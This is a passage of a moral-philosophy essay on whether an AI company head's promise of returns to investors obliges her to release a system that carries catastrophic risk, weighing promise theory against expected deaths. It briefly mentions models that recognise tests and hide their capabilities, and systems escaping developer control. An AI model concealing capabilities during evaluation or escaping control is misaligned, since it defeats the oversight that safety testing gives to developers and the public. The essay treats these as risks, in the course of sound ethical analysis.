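Shiffrin's position depends on how she separates promises to do wrong from double bookings. In Zhang's example, Abbey promises Carl that she will go to his party and then promises Ben that she will stay away. On Shiffrin's account, Carl and Ben each acquire only the right to decide, as between himself and Abbey, whether she goes, so both promises bind. A man who promises to murder someone has no such right to give away. The company head could likewise let the investors decide her business strategy, as between her and them, but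 she could not give them a right to endanger strangers because she had no such right herself. Calling the release inherently immoral is awkward, though, because the same release might be acceptable a year later.

Zhang also gives three signs that a promise to murder creates no duty. The promise gives the promisor no reason to kill, the promisee has no right to demand the killing, and the promisor has nothing to lament when he does not kill. For the company head, the signs are mixed. The investors have no right to demand that she endanger anyone, but she can properly be sorry that they will earn less, though not that the public was kept safe. So perhaps her promise still gives her a reason to look after the investors, though not by releasing the system.

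Thomson would ask whether the investors were at fault in accepting the promise. They had some warning, since *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all run AI companies, among the people who have worried publicly about existential risk from AI. But an ordinary investor who expected the company to be careful did nothing wrong, just as someone who buys shares in an airline, knowing that planes sometimes crash, is not asking it to skip maintenance.

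Thomson has an answer to the worry that, if the ordinary investors do have claims, enough of them would add up to a reason for releasing the system, as the claims of Sam's thirty accomplices threatened to. She thinks the strength of a claim depends on how much the promisee stands to lose. Waiting a year costs the investors $2 billion in total, however many there are, so the more investors there are, the weaker each one's claim is on average. If there are 100,000, the average loss is $20,000, and if there are 200,000, it is $10,000.

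Owens is a surprising case here, since he defends the idea that immoral promises can bind. In his example of a promised holiday, the promise excludes the attractions of a later invitation as a reason to stay at home, but it does not exclude an injury. If the injury alone is bad enough to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds and the promisor does not wrong her friend. If the injury is slight and justifies staying only together with the better invitation, she does wrong him.

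The company head's promise excludes many reasons she might otherwise act on, such as a wish to run the company for her friends' benefit. It is hard to believe that anyone meant it to exclude the danger of a million deaths. If that danger is enough to justify refusing, then on Owens's own principles she does not wrong the ordinary investors by refusing. But Felix did try to exclude it, so Owens would have to say either that she wrongs him or that his terms were so abhorrent that being able to bind oneself to them has no value.

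Felix had little reason to rely on the company head anyway. Zhang argues that a promise normally reassures people because it shows that the promisor takes her moral reasons seriously. If Aiden promises Bella that he will murder her neighbour, he asks her to trust his sense of obligation while showing that he is ready to ignore it. Felix likewise expected the company head to keep her word because breaking it would be wrong, while asking her to disregard a much greater wrong.

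### How much the promise would have to weigh

Suppose the promise does bind her and has some weight. By Smith's arithmetic, it changes what she ought to do only if breaking it is bad enough to outweigh the moral difference between her options without the promise. Waiting a year costs the investors $2 billion and prevents 999 deaths on average. The promise would therefore justify releasing the system now only if breaking it were about as bad as 999 deaths, minus however much the $2 billion matters apart from the promise.

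No ordinary promise about money comes near to justifying hundreds of deaths. Owens holds that when an obligation gives someone a strong reason to perform, it does so because of the interests it protects, and the interest here is the same $2 billion. The promise may make the loss more serious than if she had promised nothing, but it cannot plausibly make it as bad as hundreds of deaths. Owens doubts that a promise could justify even a bank robbery, which might hurt nobody.

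The extra year costs about $2 million for each death it prevents, and people often decline to spend that much to make themselves safer. But they bear the risk themselves, whereas here the investors would get the money and other people would die.

### The case for releasing the system

An executive who wanted to release the system would have better arguments than her promise. She could say that experts dispute the danger, that no law forbids the release, that rivals would go ahead anyway, and that the system would do much good. She could add that if these points made the choice close, her promise should settle it.

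To see how much the promise adds to the case for releasing the system, suppose that all the investors waived it. If releasing the system would still be right, something else justifies it. If it would be wrong, the executive was relying on the promise to justify endangering the public.

Researchers disagree about how great the danger is. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme optimism and pessimism drive too many debates and hinder effective governance. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue*, review the unstated assumptions behind claims that AI threatens human existence. By contrast, Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages, though he accepts that others may contest this.

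So even if the company head sincerely believes that the chance of disaster is 1 in a billion, that does not settle the matter. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, the legal philosopher Oberdiek objects to defining risk by what the person imposing it believes, because that definition cannot explain why we blame someone who thought her conduct was safe but ignored evidence that it was dangerous. He also thinks past frequencies are not a sufficient guide, partly because one can classify the same event in countless ways. A new kind of AI system also has hardly any track record.

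Riedener and Schwind also make duties depend mainly on evidence, but one of their examples does not help investors who reasonably think the danger is exaggerated, though it might seem to. Rose, then a Christian, promised to help baptise Sam's daughter, and later lost her faith. If Sam still reasonably believes that baptism is good for his child, Rose owes him her help, even though she now thinks it does no good. Rose and Sam disagree about whether keeping the promise would benefit his daughter, whereas everybody agrees that the release would make the investors money. The investors and the company head disagree about harm to other people, and investors have no special authority on that.

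Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly before a release that the risk is small. He thinks current tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that can recognise a test may hide what it can do. This standard may be too demanding, since nobody can prove that there are no unknown dangers. But if good evidence did show that the risk was tiny, the executive could release the system, and her promise would give her a reason to do so. The promise does not help her judge the evidence, and it may give her a motive to read it too favourably.

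Companies have also made promises about this danger to people other than investors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that sixteen companies promised in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. It adds that the thresholds companies had set by then were mostly defined by what a model can do, and that it is unclear whether they keep risk to an acceptable level. If her company was one of the sixteen, she can hardly argue that promises must be kept while ignoring this one.

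The absence of a law against the release shows little by itself. When *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* appeared in 2025, existing rules mostly dealt with other matters, such as privacy and consumer safety. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it does not forbid the release. Legality matters more when legislators have studied a risk and decided to permit it, as they have with cars, because the public's representatives have then accepted the risk independently of any promise to investors.

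The argument about rivals is stronger. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The story of AI might be this*, OpenAI changed its internal policy to say that it might release a high-risk model if a competitor has done so. Whether a rival's release excuses hers depends on the kind of danger. If each system might escape its developer's control, her release adds a second danger and raises the expected deaths from 1,000 to 2,000. If the danger is that a model teaches people to make a weapon, and a rival's model already does so, hers adds little. Her refusal would then lose the investors money and make hardly anyone safer, so her promise could properly decide the matter. But she would need to know that the rival had released its model, not just fear that it would, because if every company acted on that fear, each would give the others an excuse to release.

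Large benefits could justify the release even without a promise. Suppose the system would help doctors save 5,000 lives a year. Waiting a year would prevent 999 deaths on average, but 5,000 patients would die who could have been saved. She would then have a strong reason to go ahead for the patients' sake, even if the investors had freed her from her promise. The risk would still fall on people who might not benefit. Endörfer asks what we owe to people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe and foreseeable harm from a risky activity that does society a lot of good. If we owe them compensation, it should probably come out of the profits before the investors get their share.

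Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development over a 2% chance of human extinction, because advanced AI might save us from other threats. Häggström replies that a company cannot treat 2% as acceptable for each new model. After 35 releases that each carry this risk, extinction would be more likely than not.

Her promise to the investors can matter in close cases. Suppose that after the year of safety work, her engineers propose a second year, which would cost another $2 billion and reduce the chance of disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. Expected deaths would fall from one to a half. If releasing the system after one year would be acceptable even without the promise, then the promise is a good reason not to wait another year. Lin would not class this promise with promises to steal or kill.

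An executive who owes her investors a return will find it easy to believe that her case is a close one. Her favourable estimates of the danger, the rivals' plans and the benefits may each be reasonable, but together they could reduce the expected deaths in her calculation from 1,000 to one. She should therefore get the estimates from someone who has made no promise to the investors.

### What she still owes the investors

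If she refuses to release the system, she owes the investors at least an explanation. Nearly every account supports this, and it is a small burden. She should tell all of them at the same time, because those who heard early could sell their shares to people who did not know. She should also stop raising money on the old promise and tell new investors that avoiding such dangers takes priority over their returns, as OpenAI's operating agreement did. She can leave out details that would help someone misuse the system.

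The executive can also ask the investors to release her from the promise. If they agree, withholding the system breaks no promise in anyone's view. If they refuse, she still may not deploy it, because the investors cannot waive the public's claims.

The company head's next duty is to earn the investors a return in a safer way. Riedener and Schwind support this most directly, because the purpose of the promise, to make the investors money, was legitimate and still stands after she refuses. In one of their examples, Norah promises to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but somebody takes it to the mountains and brings it back to her on Sunday. She must then give it to Oscar that day. The company head should likewise release the system once the safety work is done, and if the work fails she should look for other products. She cannot treat a safer world as the investors' return. In another example,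 Alice promises to meet Brandon at the pub because he has had a bad week. Riedener and Schwind think she may not send him records instead without his agreement, even if they would cheer him up as much.

Repayment is more complicated, because the investors might mean different sums by it. One is the extra profit from releasing the system now. She does not owe them that, since it would have come from endangering other people, and Sam's friends could not claim their lost takings either. Another is the fall in the value of their shares. Someone who bought shares when the market valued the company at $60 billion has lost about 3% if it is now worth $58 billion. If she hid the danger when he bought, she wronged him, and he has a good claim for compensation. If she did not know and could not have known, he took a business risk and lost.

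The remaining sum is the money the investors paid in. Early investors probably have shares worth much more than they paid, so they have lost nothing that she could repay. If the company gave up the system and had no other use for its cash, it should return the cash to its shareholders. But that money in effect belongs to all of them, so a payment to some would come partly from the rest. She should offer Felix his money back in any case. If his terms gave him no claim, she has no good title to what he paid for them, and Cicero thought that a man who breaks such a promise must give up what he was offered for it.

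The board may order her to release the system anyway. She has no duty to obey an order to commit a crime or a tort, but if the release is lawful she may be unable to refuse and keep her job. Resigning ends her duty to carry out the board's instructions but does not protect anybody if her successor then releases the system, so she should first try to persuade the directors and, if she controls enough votes, replace them. She may do more good by refusing openly and making the board dismiss her, because the directors would then have to explain their decision. If she does resign, she should give the investors her reasons, and the danger may be grave enough that she ought to warn the public as well.
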